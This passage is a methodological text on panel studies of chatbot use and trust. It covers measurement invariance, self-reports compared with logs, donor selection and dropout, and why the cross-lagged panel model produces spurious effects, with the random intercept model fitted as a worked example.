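| Configural | Which items belong together | Ratings of the chatbot's competence and of its dependability, once a single attitude, separate into two |
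| Weak | Loadings | Almost everyone comes to agree that the chatbot beats a novice, so this item no longer separates trusting people from wary ones |
| Strong | Loadings and intercepts | New models pause before answering, so people rate the chatbot as slower although they trust it as much as before |

To test for invariance, a researcher fits a model with the same structure in every wave but lets the loadings and intercepts vary. If that model fits, the researcher sets the loadings equal across waves and checks whether the fit becomes significantly worse, usually with a chi-square difference test. The researcher then does the same for the intercepts. In a large sample, trivial differences can make the fit significantly worse, so it helps to also look at the size of the misfit. If a single item is responsible, the researcher can let its loading or intercept vary across waves and hold the rest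 equal.

Comparing average trust between waves requires equal intercepts. If ratings of the chatbot's speed fell by 0.8 points for reasons unrelated to trust, the average of the eight items would fall by 0.1. Models of who rises or falls relative to the group require only equal loadings, because subtracting each wave's average removes any shift that is the same for everyone.

Some of the published alphas suggest problems with the scales. For a Tübingen scale that combines worries about AI with hopes for it, alpha fell from 0.64 in the first wave to 0.39 in the fifth, then rose to 0.48. Hopes and worries may have become less like opposite ends of one attitude, so analysts should at least try treating them as two separate attitudes. For a three-item scale of how much people enjoy thinking, alpha was negative in all four waves that included it. The most likely cause is that someone forgot to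 reverse-score an item, which is worth fixing before testing invariance.

Invariance tests detect items that shift differently from one another, so they can miss a shift that affects every item equally. If people have a different product in mind from one wave to the next, such a shift can look like a real change in trust. Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans in February 2026 what type of AI first came to mind, and 29 percent named chatbots, 8 percent robots and science fiction, and 7 percent images and videos. Someone who thinks of film robots in one wave and ChatGPT in the next may answer every question about "AI" more favorably without having changed their mind about either.

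Naming a product helps only if it is the same product each time. Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien's *AI Trends_Wave6*, the final Tübingen questionnaire, counts ChatGPT, Siri and Alexa as AI and asks about trust in each person's favourite. If a man rates his trust in Alexa at 2.5 and in ChatGPT at 3.5 throughout the study, his score will rise by a full point when his favourite changes from Alexa to ChatGPT. The researchers recorded the favourite in each wave, so analysts can identify such people. In *The German Artificial Intelligence Experience and Attitude Survey (AIEAS)*, intended for large household panels, Gnambs, Griese and Zinn (2026) instead describe specific applications in work, healthcare and education and ask about those. This fixes what the question refers to, although a description written in 2026 may seem dated a few years later.

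### Self-reports, logs and donated chats

People are poor judges of their own chatbot use. In research summarised in PsyPost's *Most people rarely use AI*, members of the public estimated how often they used AI, and their estimates correlated only moderately with their browsing records.

Self-reports of purpose seem to be worse, and the errors are systematic. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared what 52 people said about their chatbot use with 140,000 prompts from their histories. The study focused on requests for a judgement or decision on a personal matter, rather than for information or help in thinking it through. Only 12 people correctly named their most frequent kind of request. When a judgement-seeking kind was among a person's top three, they ranked it in the bottom three or left it out 49 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for the other kinds. Participants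 may have interpreted the categories differently from how the software applied them to their prompts, but 92 percent agreed that the resulting report was accurate.

A constant error has little effect on a within-person analysis. If someone always underreports her chatbot use by an hour, subtracting her average from each report removes the error. Subtraction does not remove errors that change over time. For example, press coverage of people who let chatbots run their lives could make users reluctant to admit to doing the same, so reported use would fall while actual use stayed level.

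Logs don't depend on participants' memory or candour, but they miss some use. Pew Research Center (2025) collected a month of web addresses that people visited in a browser on a tracked device, which leaves out phone apps and untracked work computers. Chat histories usually cover one service. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) asked ChatGPT users whether they also used other chatbots more than once a month, but collected no histories from those services. If a participant moved half her conversations to Claude, her ChatGPT history would show her use falling by half, even though her total use hadn't changed.

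Unlike a questionnaire, a full account history records use from before the study began. For *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), 36 undergraduates donated their entire account histories, the earliest from December 2022. Such records let a researcher distinguish two-year users from newcomers in the first wave and see how much exposure each has already had.

People who donate their chat logs differ systematically from other users. *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* covers users of Character.AI, a service for talking with fictional characters, and 237 of these users donated their logs. In a regression, donors were more likely to be single, had used the service for longer, disclosed more about themselves and had lower well-being. Each extra point on a scale of how intensely people used the service was associated with about 43 percent lower odds of donating. (One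 sentence in the supplement gives the opposite direction for intensity, but the regression table and its caption both show lower odds.) The researchers corrected for selection with a Heckman model, which estimates each person's chance of donating and adjusts the main analysis for it. Their equation for that chance included age, gender, relationship status and length of use but left out intensity, self-disclosure and well-being, so the correction may not have removed the bias from those three.

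Such a correction may not work for another service. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) cites a study of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in which the donation rate and the kinds of people who donated differed by platform.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* found that 425 people who donated their records of online survey work and 342 who did not reported using ChatGPT about equally often. But all 767 were already selected as established users, so the comparison provides little evidence about people who would never donate anything. Researchers may also screen out beginners. The 300 donors in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) had to have at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excludes the early weeks of use unless researchers recover them from the donated history. *Attention to Non-Adopters*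 (2025) points out that interaction logs contain only active and frequent users.

A sensible compromise is to ask everyone about their use in every wave and collect logs from those who agree. In that group, researchers can check whether errors in self-reports change over time or vary with trust.

### Hours, purpose and delegation

Hours, purpose and delegation are different exposures, and they can move in opposite directions. A student who spends an hour asking a chatbot to criticise her essay uses it for longer than one who has it write the essay in five minutes, but she delegates less of the work. If she later has the chatbot write her essays, her hours will fall as her delegation rises.

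The Tübingen questionnaires ask separately how often people use AI, what they use it for (such as writing, information search and emotional support), and how much AI help they would want with eight writing tasks. The question about help measures a preference. Only the final wave asked how many tasks people had completed entirely with AI assistance, so the panel cannot show whether that behaviour changed.

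Measures of use and dependence should not share items. The Character.AI intensity scale has seven items, including daily time spent chatting, but two of them, feeling out of touch after a break and being sorry if the chatbots disappeared, are closer to dependence than to use. A model separating behaviour from attitude fitted slightly better, but the two parts had a correlation of 0.88 and the choice made little difference to the results, so the researchers averaged all seven items. That may be adequate for a study of well-being, but in a study of whether use leads to dependence, it would include part of the outcome in the measure of exposure. Even if true use and true dependence were uncorrelated and equally variable, a score that averaged the two would have a correlation of 0.71 with dependence.

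The Tübingen trust scale has a milder version of this problem because one item measures whether people like using their favourite AI for decision making. An analyst studying how delegation affects trust should repeat the analysis without that item. The Tübingen reliance scale covers feeling unprotected without access to AI, which fits the definition of dependence. It also covers fear that AI will replace one's skills, which people can feel without depending on AI.

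### Error in the earlier belief

Researchers often try to isolate the effect of chatbot use by adjusting for the trust people reported earlier. Because those reports contain random error, the adjustment removes only part of the influence of earlier trust, and the rest can look like an effect of use.

Of the people who scored exactly 50 for trust in the first wave, some really trust chatbots more than that and some less. If heavy users are more trusting in general, the heavy users who scored 50 will tend to have higher true trust than the light users who scored 50. In the next wave, these heavy users will on average score higher than the light users, even if chatbots have no effect on anyone.

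To put numbers on this, suppose that use has no effect at all. True trust and use have a correlation of r = 0.5 in the first wave, and a difference of one SD in true trust carries forward as b = 0.8 SD in the second. If R is the reliability of the earlier trust score, a regression of later trust on earlier trust and earlier use gives this coefficient for use:

false effect = b × r × (1 − R) ÷ (1 − R × r²)

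| Reliability of the earlier score | False effect of one SD of use on later trust |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 SD |
| 0.8 | 0.10 SD |
| 0.6 | 0.19 SD |

At a reliability of 0.8, the false effect would usually be statistically significant in a panel of 1,000 people. A larger sample would make researchers more confident in the false effect without correcting it.

A multiple-indicator model reduces the problem by treating trust as an unobserved quantity behind several items. A mistake in answering one item doesn't affect the others, so the model estimates trust from what the items have in common and calculates the lagged effects between these estimates. It should also allow for habits that affect one item in every wave, such as a person's dislike of the word "reliable". Averaging the items and treating the average as exact would leave some error. At the reliability of 0.87 typical of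 the Tübingen trust scale, the false effect in this example would still be 0.07 SD.

The method cannot remove errors that all the items share. If someone is in a bad mood on the day of the survey and marks every item down, that error becomes part of the estimate of trust. The method also does not work for a single question, such as the Tübingen question about frequency of use. In that case, an analyst can assume a reliability of, say, 0.7, fix the error variance to match, and check whether the conclusion still holds at 0.6 and 0.8.

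### Repeated surveys and selective dropout

Answering questions about a habit can change the habit. After Cheng and colleagues showed participants an analysis of their own chats, 19 of the 52 said they intended to ask AI for judgements and decisions less often. The researchers did not measure whether they did, but giving people such feedback between waves of a panel could change the AI use being measured. Ordinary questionnaires probably have weaker effects. Participants in the Tübingen study saw the same 18 factual statements about AI in every wave and could have looked up the answers in between, so a rise in knowledge might come from the survey itself. Researchers can test for this by recruiting similar new people in a later wave and comparing their answers with those of returning participants. The Tübingen team could not make this comparison because it invited only first-wave participants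 to later waves.

*Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set* (Henestrosa, 2025), a draft guide to the data, reports that the sample fell from 1,007 participants in the first wave to 514 in the sixth, while the share using AI rose from 76 to 89 percent. That means there were about 766 users and 241 non-users at the start, and 459 users and 55 non-users at the end. The share would have risen just as much without anyone taking up AI if 60 percent of the original users and only 23 percent of the non-users had stayed.

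Readers can also use the draft to check who left. The researchers asked about education, income and age only in the first wave, so any later change in the averages reflects who was still answering. Average education fell from 4.37 to 4.15 on a six-point scale, which implies an average of about 4.60 among the people missing from the last wave, roughly a third of an SD above those who remained. By the same calculation, the missing people were about three and a half years younger.

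Differences in education between people who drop out and people who stay would matter less than differences in trust or use. The more relevant test is whether people's latest trust, latest use and any recent change in either predict who answers the next wave. If they do, the analysis should include them. Multiple imputation, which fills in each missing answer several times with plausible values, can then correct the estimates if people with the same recorded history were equally likely to drop out regardless of their current trust.

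The panel's own data cannot confirm that condition, because the current trust of people who left is unknown. Analysts can instead calculate how bad the missing values would have to be to cancel a finding. Suppose trust rose by 0.10 points among the 514 people who remained. If it fell by 0.10 among the 493 who were missing, the average change across all 1,007 would be almost zero. A finding is much more convincing if it holds under such an assumption.

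The questionnaire's design caused some of the missing data in Tübingen. The final survey ended immediately for anyone who neither used AI nor was open to using it, so a person who had given up on AI would be missing from its results. Only current users were asked about trust, so someone who stopped using AI because she no longer trusted it would have no trust score after stopping, and a new user has none from before starting. Analysts can use the general attitude scale for these people, since everyone answered it.

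Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien's *Data for the HMC (Human Machine Communication) project* describes a change in who was invited to each wave that may help researchers study dropout. At first, the researchers invited only people who had completed the previous wave. From the fourth wave, they invited everyone from the first wave, partly because few participants saw AI as a social actor and they wanted more who did. Anyone who returned after a gap provides some evidence about what happens to people who leave, although those who return may differ from those who never do.

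Routine errors can also look like change. According to notes in Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien's *Preproccessing HMC longitudinal study* (2025), one item about comfort with delegating tasks was missing for everybody in the first wave. If people find the task in that item unusually easy to delegate, adding it in the second wave would raise everyone's score. The *Database API Reference* gives an alpha for the first wave, so the problem may have been fixed, but an analyst should check before comparing the first two waves.

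### Recording which model people used

Chatbot companies replace their models while a panel is running, often without changing the product name. The Tübingen questionnaires record a participant's favourite chatbot, such as ChatGPT, but not which model was answering. *ChatGPT and U(X)* (2025), a review of research on people's experience of ChatGPT, found that 21 of 58 reports omitted the version and 55 omitted whether participants had free or paid access.

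A new model can change what people ask as well as the answers they get. Cheng and colleagues analysed a three-week trial in which 1,015 people were randomly assigned to talk with a flattering, challenging or balanced chatbot. Requests for judgements and decisions made up 5.4 percent of messages to the flattering version and 5.5 percent to the challenging one, but 4.4 percent to the balanced one. A software update between waves could similarly change what people use a chatbot for.

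An update can also be a time-varying confounder, since a better model may increase both use and trust. If everyone receives it at once and responds alike, the change in each wave's average accounts for its effect. But if paying subscribers get it three months early, their use and trust may both rise while other people's don't, and an analysis that ignores which AI model people used will attribute the whole gain in trust to the extra use. Few users could name the version they used last month, but the ChatGPT exports in *Bowling with ChatGPT* record when each conversation began and which model answered. Without exports, researchers can ask about the product and subscription in each wave and match the survey dates to the company's release dates.

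## Why the standard cross-lagged panel model misleads

With several waves of panel data on chatbot use and trust, a researcher can ask whether use predicts later trust, trust predicts later use, or both. Researchers usually use the cross-lagged panel model (CLPM) for this, which adjusts each prediction for the person's previous score. This adjustment removes only part of the differences between people that existed before the study, even when people answer every question without error, though many researchers assume it removes them all.

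### The two equations

The CLPM has one equation for each variable:

Use(i, t) = a₁ + b₁ × Use(i, t − 1) + c₁ × Trust(i, t − 1) + e₁(i, t)

Trust(i, t) = a₂ + b₂ × Trust(i, t − 1) + c₂ × Use(i, t − 1) + e₂(i, t)

Here i stands for a person and t for a wave, so Trust(i, t − 1) is that person's trust one wave earlier. The intercepts a₁ and a₂ let the group's average rise or fall over time. The autoregressive effects b₁ and b₂ show how strongly each variable predicts itself at the next wave, and the cross-lagged effects c₁ and c₂ show how strongly it predicts the other variable, given that variable's earlier value. The residuals e₁ and e₂ are the parts of use and trust that the earlier scores don't predict. They can correlate within a wave, since one event can affect both. The model takes the first wave's scores as given because no earlier scores exist to predict them. The intercepts and effects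 can differ from wave to wave, although researchers often hold b and c constant when the waves are evenly spaced.

In a study of chatbot influence, the main coefficient of interest is c₂. It is the predicted difference in current trust between two people who had the same trust in the previous wave but whose use in that wave differed by one unit.

Before the CLPM, researchers often compared two correlations: use with trust one wave later, and trust with use one wave later. They treated the earlier variable in the larger correlation as the cause. According to Usami, criticism of this method, notably by Rogosa in 1980, and better software for fitting the CLPM helped it spread from the 1990s onwards.

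The old method of comparing cross-lagged correlations fails when one variable is more stable than the other. Suppose use and trust correlate at 0.5 in the first wave and neither affects the other. If trust carries over strongly to the next wave (0.8) and use only weakly (0.4), early use will correlate with later trust at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, while early trust will correlate with later use at 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. Use then looks like the cause only because trust is more stable.

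The CLPM corrects this mistake. With two waves and scores standardised to a variance of 1, its estimate of the effect of use on trust is:

c₂ = (L − r × S) ÷ (1 − r²)

The model estimates the effect of use on later trust as (L − rS) ÷ (1 − r²), where L is the correlation between use and trust one wave later, r is the correlation between use and trust in the same wave, and S is the correlation between trust in one wave and trust in the next. In the example, the estimate is (0.40 − 0.5 × 0.8) ÷ 0.75 = 0, which is correct. The estimated effect of trust on later use is also zero.

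Real data show the same problem with comparing correlations. Replication Index's *Why Most Cross-Lagged Models Are False*, a blog post, examines four yearly surveys of students at the University of California, Berkeley. Depression correlated at −0.44 with self-esteem a year later, while self-esteem correlated at −0.36 with depression a year later. This difference may not mean that depression is the cause, because self-esteem was also much more stable, with an average correlation of 0.76 from one year to the next, compared with 0.43 for depression.

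### Why last wave's score is not enough

The CLPM works in the example above because last wave's trust contains everything about a person's past that matters for their trust now. This is not true if each person has a usual level of trust that they tend to return to.

Suppose Dana and Eli both scored 50 for trust in the last wave. Dana's usual level is 60, but a chatbot had just given her several wrong answers. Eli's usual level is 40, but a chatbot had just fixed his spreadsheet. If 30 percent of any departure from a person's usual level remains at the next wave, Dana's expected score this wave is 60 − 3 = 57 and Eli's is 40 + 3 = 43. Adjusting for last wave's score treats them as the same, even though their expected scores now differ by 14 points.

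A researcher who knew their usual levels could predict this gap. The CLPM uses only one earlier trust score, which is an imperfect measure of a person's usual level. Last wave's chatbot use also helps predict that level if people who are usually trusting are also usually heavy users. Among everyone who scored 50, the heavy users will include more people like Dana and the light users more people like Eli. The heavy users' trust will therefore be higher on average in the next wave, and the difference will appear in the model as an effect of their chatbot use.

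The previous section described a similar false effect caused by random error in the earlier trust score. Here, though, the score of 50 accurately records how much Dana trusted chatbots that week, so neither a better questionnaire nor a multiple-indicator model would solve the problem.

### The size of the false effect

Suppose that use and trust each have a variance of 1, and that half of each variance comes from stable differences between people. These stable parts correlate at 0.6, perhaps because curious people use and trust chatbots more. The other half is temporary, and 30 percent of any temporary departure carries over to the next wave. Use and trust have no within-person link, so a week of unusually heavy use does not help predict the same person's trust in that week or later.

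Only the stable parts connect use with trust, so their correlation in the same wave is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. Their correlation one wave apart is also 0.30, because the stable parts have not changed. The correlation between trust and itself one wave later is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. The CLPM estimate is therefore:

c₂ = (0.30 − 0.30 × 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.09) = 0.105 ÷ 0.91 = 0.115

The figures for use are the same, so c₁ is also 0.115. An analyst would conclude, as NORC did from its polls, that use and trust reinforce each other, although neither affects the other. With a panel of about 370 people, each false effect would have an 80 percent chance of being statistically significant. The model also estimates the autoregressive effects at 0.615 instead of 0.3, because it treats people's stable levels as strong carryover.

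If the other assumptions stay the same, the false effect equals 0.42 × s × (1 − s) ÷ (1 − 0.36 × s²), where s is the stable share of the variance.

| Stable share of variance | Correlation of use and trust in the same wave | Correlation of trust with itself one wave later | False cross-lagged effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.475 | 0.081 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.115 |
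| 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.825 | 0.099 |
| 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.053 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 1 | 0 |

The false effect peaks at 0.117, when about 56 percent of the variance is stable. It is zero when there are no stable differences, because people then have no usual level of trust for use to predict. It is also zero when all the variance is stable, because last wave's trust then measures a person's usual trust exactly and use adds no information. The effect also disappears if the stable parts of use and trust are uncorrelated, and it becomes negative if they are negatively correlated.

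Many psychological and behavioural measures probably fall in the range where the bias is large. Usami used surveys of young people in Tokyo at ages 10, 12 and 14 to estimate that the stable share was about 25 percent for depressive symptoms, 48 percent for bedtime, 55 percent for sleep duration and 75 percent for body mass index. The shares for chatbot use and trust may differ, but a share near 0 or 100 percent would be surprising for either.

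Researchers sometimes add scores from two waves back, which helps the model account for each person's usual level. In the example with a stable share of one half, this reduces the false effect of last wave's use on trust to 0.058. But use from two waves back then also has a false effect of 0.058, so the total is about the same as before.

### Errors of existence, order and sign

Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015) started the current dispute with *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*. They derived how estimates from the cross-lagged panel model (CLPM) relate to those from a model with random intercepts, and used simulations to show that the CLPM can produce spurious results. They warned that it can mislead researchers about whether an effect exists, whether it is positive or negative, and which of two effects is larger.

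Besides producing the false effect of 0.115, the CLPM can also make one effect look larger than the other when they are equal. If 80 percent of the variance in use is stable but only 40 percent of the variance in trust is, with everything else unchanged, the CLPM gives an effect of 0.16 for use on later trust and 0.05 for trust on later use. A researcher might report that use is the main driver, although both true effects are still zero. In this setup, the less stable variable always looks more like the effect, because its earlier score predicts its usual level less well.

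The CLPM can also get the sign of a real effect wrong. Suppose that one unit of use above a person's usual level lowers her trust by 0.1 units in the next wave. If the variances, the stable parts and the carryover are the same as in the original example, and new disturbances to use and trust are unrelated, the CLPM estimate is +0.07. The stable parts raise the estimate by more than the real effect lowers it.

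*Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* (Lucas, 2023) reports simulations with assumptions meant to be realistic. The CLPM was very likely to find cross-lagged effects that did not exist, and it sometimes underestimated effects that did. The bias in the example has been upward so far, but if the true effect of a departure from usual use is +0.30, the CLPM estimate is 0.26. The estimate is too low because half of the variation in use consists of stable differences, which have no effect on trust here, and the model averages over these differences and the departures from usual use. Readers therefore cannot correct a published CLPM estimate by assuming that the true effect is smaller.

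### Results from real panels

Simulation results depend on their designers' assumptions, so evidence from real surveys is more persuasive. The preprint *The Cross-Lagged Panel Model Almost Always Provides Evidence for Causal Effects* applied the CLPM to pairs of variables from a large longitudinal study, selected at random from pairs with a correlation between 0.20 and 0.70 in a single wave. The model produced significant effects in 98 percent of the pairs. Models that allow for stable traits or for influences specific to one wave produced fewer.

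Some of those pairs may be cause and effect, and nobody knows how many, so 98 percent is not the rate of false findings. Large samples can make tiny effects significant, but that doesn't fully explain the result, because the median effect among the random pairs was larger than the median in the published literature. The result suggests that a significant CLPM effect is almost no evidence for a theory. Even if the model detected every real effect, a significant result would be only 1 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 1.02 times as likely for a causal pair as for a correlated pair chosen at random.

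Changing the model can also change the conclusion. Usami analysed six waves of data on 4,671 adolescents in Minnesota to see how exposure to smoking in films was related to how much they smoked. The CLPM and its random intercept version gave cross-lagged effects that differed in size, statistical significance and sign. The random intercept version fitted the data better.

Researchers have rarely made this comparison. Usami, Todo and Murayama (2019), in *Modeling reciprocal effects in medical research*, reviewed 270 papers published since 2009 in medical journals, including psychology journals. Each paper used only one model, and in more than 90 percent of them it was the CLPM. Many could not have used a random intercept model because they had only two waves of data. The review's summary puts the share of two-wave studies at 49 percent, but Usami's later breakdown gives 106 papers, or 39 percent.

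Researchers cannot detect the problem with only two waves of data. In the original example, the correlations in the first two waves are exactly what they would be if there were no stable traits and the effects of 0.115 were real. Researchers can distinguish the two cases only by comparing waves that are further apart.

| Waves apart | Correlation of trust with itself if half the variance is stable and there are no effects | Correlation of trust with itself if the CLPM is right |
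|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

If people differ in their usual level of trust, the correlation between their trust at two waves falls as the waves get further apart, but settles above zero. The CLPM implies that it keeps falling towards zero, so that someone's trust today would eventually be no help in predicting their trust many waves later. Readers can check which pattern holds in any paper that reports correlations for three or more waves.

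The Berkeley data fail this check. Depression scores correlated at about 0.43 one year apart, 0.45 two years apart and 0.40 three years apart, so the correlation hardly fell. According to Replication Index, the CLPM predicted a correlation of only 0.16 between the first and last years. The post argues that the model made up part of the shortfall by using self-esteem, which is more stable, to help predict later depression. This made self-esteem appear to have an effect of about −0.19 on depression a year later.

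Replication Index then fitted a model that allows for one-off influences, such as an exam week that raises depression scores in one survey but not the next. The effect of self-esteem became slightly positive and was no longer significant. In another dataset, with 663 people and surveys two months apart, a smaller effect of −0.08 remained significant after the same change. The post's claim that the evidence for an effect of self-esteem is only a statistical artefact is therefore too strong.

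One-off influences seem to be common. *Typical Patterns of Stability in Longitudinal Data* examines more than 400 variables from a 22-year Australian panel and finds that their correlations over time often do not fit models that leave out such influences. Its simulations suggest that these models will often be badly biased. Removing each person's stable level may therefore not be enough to fix the CLPM.

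### The between-person defence

Orth, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Testing Prospective Effects in Longitudinal Research*, made the best-known case for keeping the CLPM. They agree that researchers studying within-person change should use the random intercept version. But they argue that many theories are about the consequences of differences between people, and that the CLPM can test these theories because it leaves those differences in.

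A researcher may want to know, for example, whether children with warm parents develop higher self-esteem than children with less warm parents. A random intercept model instead measures whether a child's self-esteem rises after a period in which her parents were warmer than usual. If each parent's warmth hardly varies over time, that model cannot detect an effect of warmth, even if the effect is large. Similarly, a researcher studying chatbots may want to know whether people who always use them heavily become more trusting than people who always use them lightly.

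Orth and colleagues compared seven models of self-esteem and depression in ten samples, each with at least four waves and between 326 and 8,259 people. Only the cross-lagged panel model (CLPM) and its random intercept version produced usable estimates in every sample. The random intercept version fitted better, but the CLPM's results were more consistent. Its estimates of the effect of self-esteem on depression differed by at most 0.09 between samples, compared with 0.19 for the random intercept version. Most of the extra spread seems to be imprecision, which is a drawback of the random intercept version, because its confidence intervals were also about twice as wide within each sample.

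Estimates that are consistent across panels can still be wrong. If several panels have similar shares of stable variance and similar correlations between stable traits, the false effect will be similar in all of them. In the original example, the CLPM would estimate an effect of about 0.115 in repeated large samples.

Orth and colleagues also argue that researchers should use theory, rather than fit, to choose between the two models. The CLPM is the random intercept model with all stable differences set to zero, so in a large enough sample the random intercept model will fit significantly better even if those differences are trivial. This is a reasonable warning about significance tests. But in the Berkeley data the CLPM predicted a correlation of 0.16 where the real one was 0.40. That misfit is not trivial, and it may have created the apparent effect of self-esteem.

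The defence depends mainly on what "the consequences of differences between people" means. The phrase could refer to what those differences predict. Suppose that two people have the same trust today but one uses chatbots more. In the original example, the heavier user will be more trusting in the next wave, by 0.115 for each extra unit of use, and the CLPM gets this right. Usami and colleagues accept the model as an option for forecasting. A company that wanted to know which customers would trust its chatbot next month would not need to remove their stable traits from the analysis.

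Orth and colleagues describe the effects they test as causal, so they need more than a forecast. Comparing heavy and light users reveals a causal effect only if heavy users would have trusted chatbots as much as light users do, had they used them lightly. That condition fails in the example because the traits that make people use chatbots heavily also make them trust chatbots, so the two groups would differ in trust even if they used chatbots equally. If researchers cut off a random half of the heavy users, their trust would stay the same, because use has no effect on trust in this example, but anyone who read the CLPM's estimate as causal would expect it to fall.

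The false effect also depends on how strongly temporary departures in use and trust carry over, which should not affect a measure of what years of heavy use do to people. With the stable parts of use and trust held fixed, the false effect is 0.165 if departures do not carry over at all, 0.115 if they carry over at a rate of 0.3, and 0.066 if they carry over at a rate of 0.6.

The CLPM also doesn't solve the problem of effects that take longer than the study lasts, because it cannot distinguish them from traits that people already had. Hamaker argues that progress requires thinking more about how long a process takes and using different designs and models.

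### Adjusting for measured traits

A better argument for keeping the CLPM in some studies is that a stable trait causes bias only if the analysis leaves it out. A researcher who measured every relevant trait could add them to the equations and would not need random intercepts. *Identifying Unmeasured Confounders in Panel Causal Models* (2025) describes the standard CLPM as implicitly assuming that every stable trait is either measured or unimportant. The preprint *Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model*, a reply to Lucas, argues that adjusting for observed traits remains defensible in many settings and that advice to always include random intercepts is premature.

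This is correct in principle. In the example, if the researcher had measured the traits that produce the entire 0.6 correlation between stable use and stable trust, adjusting for them would reduce the false effect to zero. But if the measured traits account for two-thirds of that correlation and are equally related to use and trust, the false effect falls only from 0.115 to 0.056, so about half remains.

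Simulations in *A comparison of different approaches for estimating cross-lagged effects* (2022) confirm that the CLPM is biased when researchers leave confounders unmeasured. Researchers studying chatbots would have to measure more than age, education and income, because general trustfulness, curiosity, loneliness and earlier experience with technology could all affect both use and trust. Few panels ask about all of these before people start using a chatbot.

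## Fitting the random intercept model: a worked example

The random intercept cross-lagged panel model (RI-CLPM) estimates each person's usual level of both variables and looks for lagged effects only among departures from those levels. Du and Yu (2026), in *Does low confidence drive reliance on AI, or does reliance erode confidence?*, fitted it to four waves of data from Chinese Language and Literature students. Their study is a good worked example because they published their correlations, data and code, and described a first attempt that failed.

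Du and Yu tested two theories. The first is that students who hand their creative writing to AI miss the practice that builds confidence, so relying on AI lowers their confidence. The second is that students who have begun to doubt themselves turn to AI to avoid the discomfort of writing alone. A university that believed the first theory might restrict AI in writing courses, but if the second is right, a restriction would take away the students' way of coping without removing their doubt. Only in the first theory does AI change what users believe, in this case about themselves.

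The sample was 387 undergraduates at three universities in eastern China, who answered in February, April, September and November 2025. Six items measured how far students delegated literary writing to AI, for example by relying on it for ideas. Du and Yu left out items about distress or withdrawal, so the scale measures delegation, not dependence. Seven items measured confidence in writing poetry, prose and short fiction. Both scales run from 1 to 5. Across the four surveys, the group averages stayed between 2.96 and 2.97 for delegation and between 3.21 and 3.23 for confidence, so any changes in individual students must have cancelled out.

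### The equations

The model first splits each score into three parts:

Reliance(i, t) = m₁(t) + I₁(i) + w₁(i, t)

Confidence(i, t) = m₂(t) + I₂(i) + w₂(i, t)

Here m is the group mean at wave t. The random intercept I is how far person i's usual level is above or below the group mean, and it is the same at every wave. The within-person deviation w is how far the person's score at wave t is above or below their expected score, m + I. Suppose the group mean for confidence is 3.2 and a student's random intercept is +0.5. Her expected score is 3.7, so if she scores 2.7, her deviation is −1.0, although her score is only 0.5 below the group mean.

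The lagged equations resemble those of the CLPM but contain only the deviations:

w₁(i, t) = b₁ × w₁(i, t − 1) + c₁ × w₂(i, t − 1) + e₁(i, t)

w₂(i, t) = b₂ × w₂(i, t − 1) + c₂ × w₁(i, t − 1) + e₂(i, t)

The autoregressive effects b₁ and b₂ are the shares of a deviation that carry over to the next wave. If b₂ is 0.4, a student who is one point less confident than usual will on average be 0.4 points below her usual level one wave later. The cross-lagged effect c₁ is the expected difference between a student's reliance and its usual level one wave after her confidence was one point above its usual level. The effect c₂ runs from reliance to later confidence. Each effect holds the other variable's earlier deviation constant. As in the CLPM, e₁ and e₂ are residuals.

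The remaining parameters are variances and covariances. The variance of I₁ measures how much students differ in their usual reliance on AI, and the covariance of I₁ and I₂ shows whether students who usually rely more on AI are usually less confident. Another covariance in each wave allows a student's reliance and confidence to deviate from their usual levels together, without assuming that either causes the other.

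The model also assumes that the random intercepts are unrelated to the deviations. In Muthen's *Hamaker RI-CLPM input* (2018), a thread on the support forum of the statistics program Mplus, Hamaker defends this assumption for studies that begin at an arbitrary point in an ongoing process. In such a study, a student's departure from her usual level in one February week should not depend on what that level is. The defence is weaker for a panel that enrols people as they start using a chatbot. Future heavy users would start furthest below their eventual level, so their first deviations would be related to their random intercepts.

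### Counting parameters

A panel can identify a model only if no other set of parameter values would produce the same variances and covariances. A first check is that the model has no more parameters than there are variances and covariances, which number T × (2T + 1) for two variables measured at T waves. The group means don't affect this comparison, because the model uses one parameter for each of them.

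| | 2 waves | 3 waves | 4 waves | 4 waves, equal paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variances and covariances in the data | 10 | 21 | 36 | 36 |
| Random intercepts (two variances, one covariance) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| First-wave deviations (two variances, one covariance) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Lagged paths | 4 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| Residuals at later waves | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Total parameters | 13 | 20 | 27 | 19 |
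| Degrees of freedom | −3 | 1 | 9 | 17 |

With two waves, the model has three parameters too many. The CLPM already uses all ten variances and covariances, leaving none to estimate the random intercepts. A user in the Mplus thread tried two waves with three added covariates. Hamaker replied that covariates might make up the shortfall, but the model would probably still fail because two waves cannot separate carryover from a stable trait.

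Three waves can, and for a single variable the calculation fits on one line. Suppose that a share s of the variance is stable, a share b of any deviation carries over, and the variance stays constant. The correlation between neighbouring waves is then r₁ = s + (1 − s) × b, and the correlation two waves apart is r₂ = s + (1 − s) × b². Solving for the two unknowns gives:

b = (r₁ − r₂) ÷ (1 − r₁)

s = (r₁ − b) ÷ (1 − b)

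In the previous section's example, trust scores had a correlation of 0.65 one wave apart and 0.545 two waves apart. Applying the formulas to these correlations gives b = 0.3 and s = 0.5, the true values.

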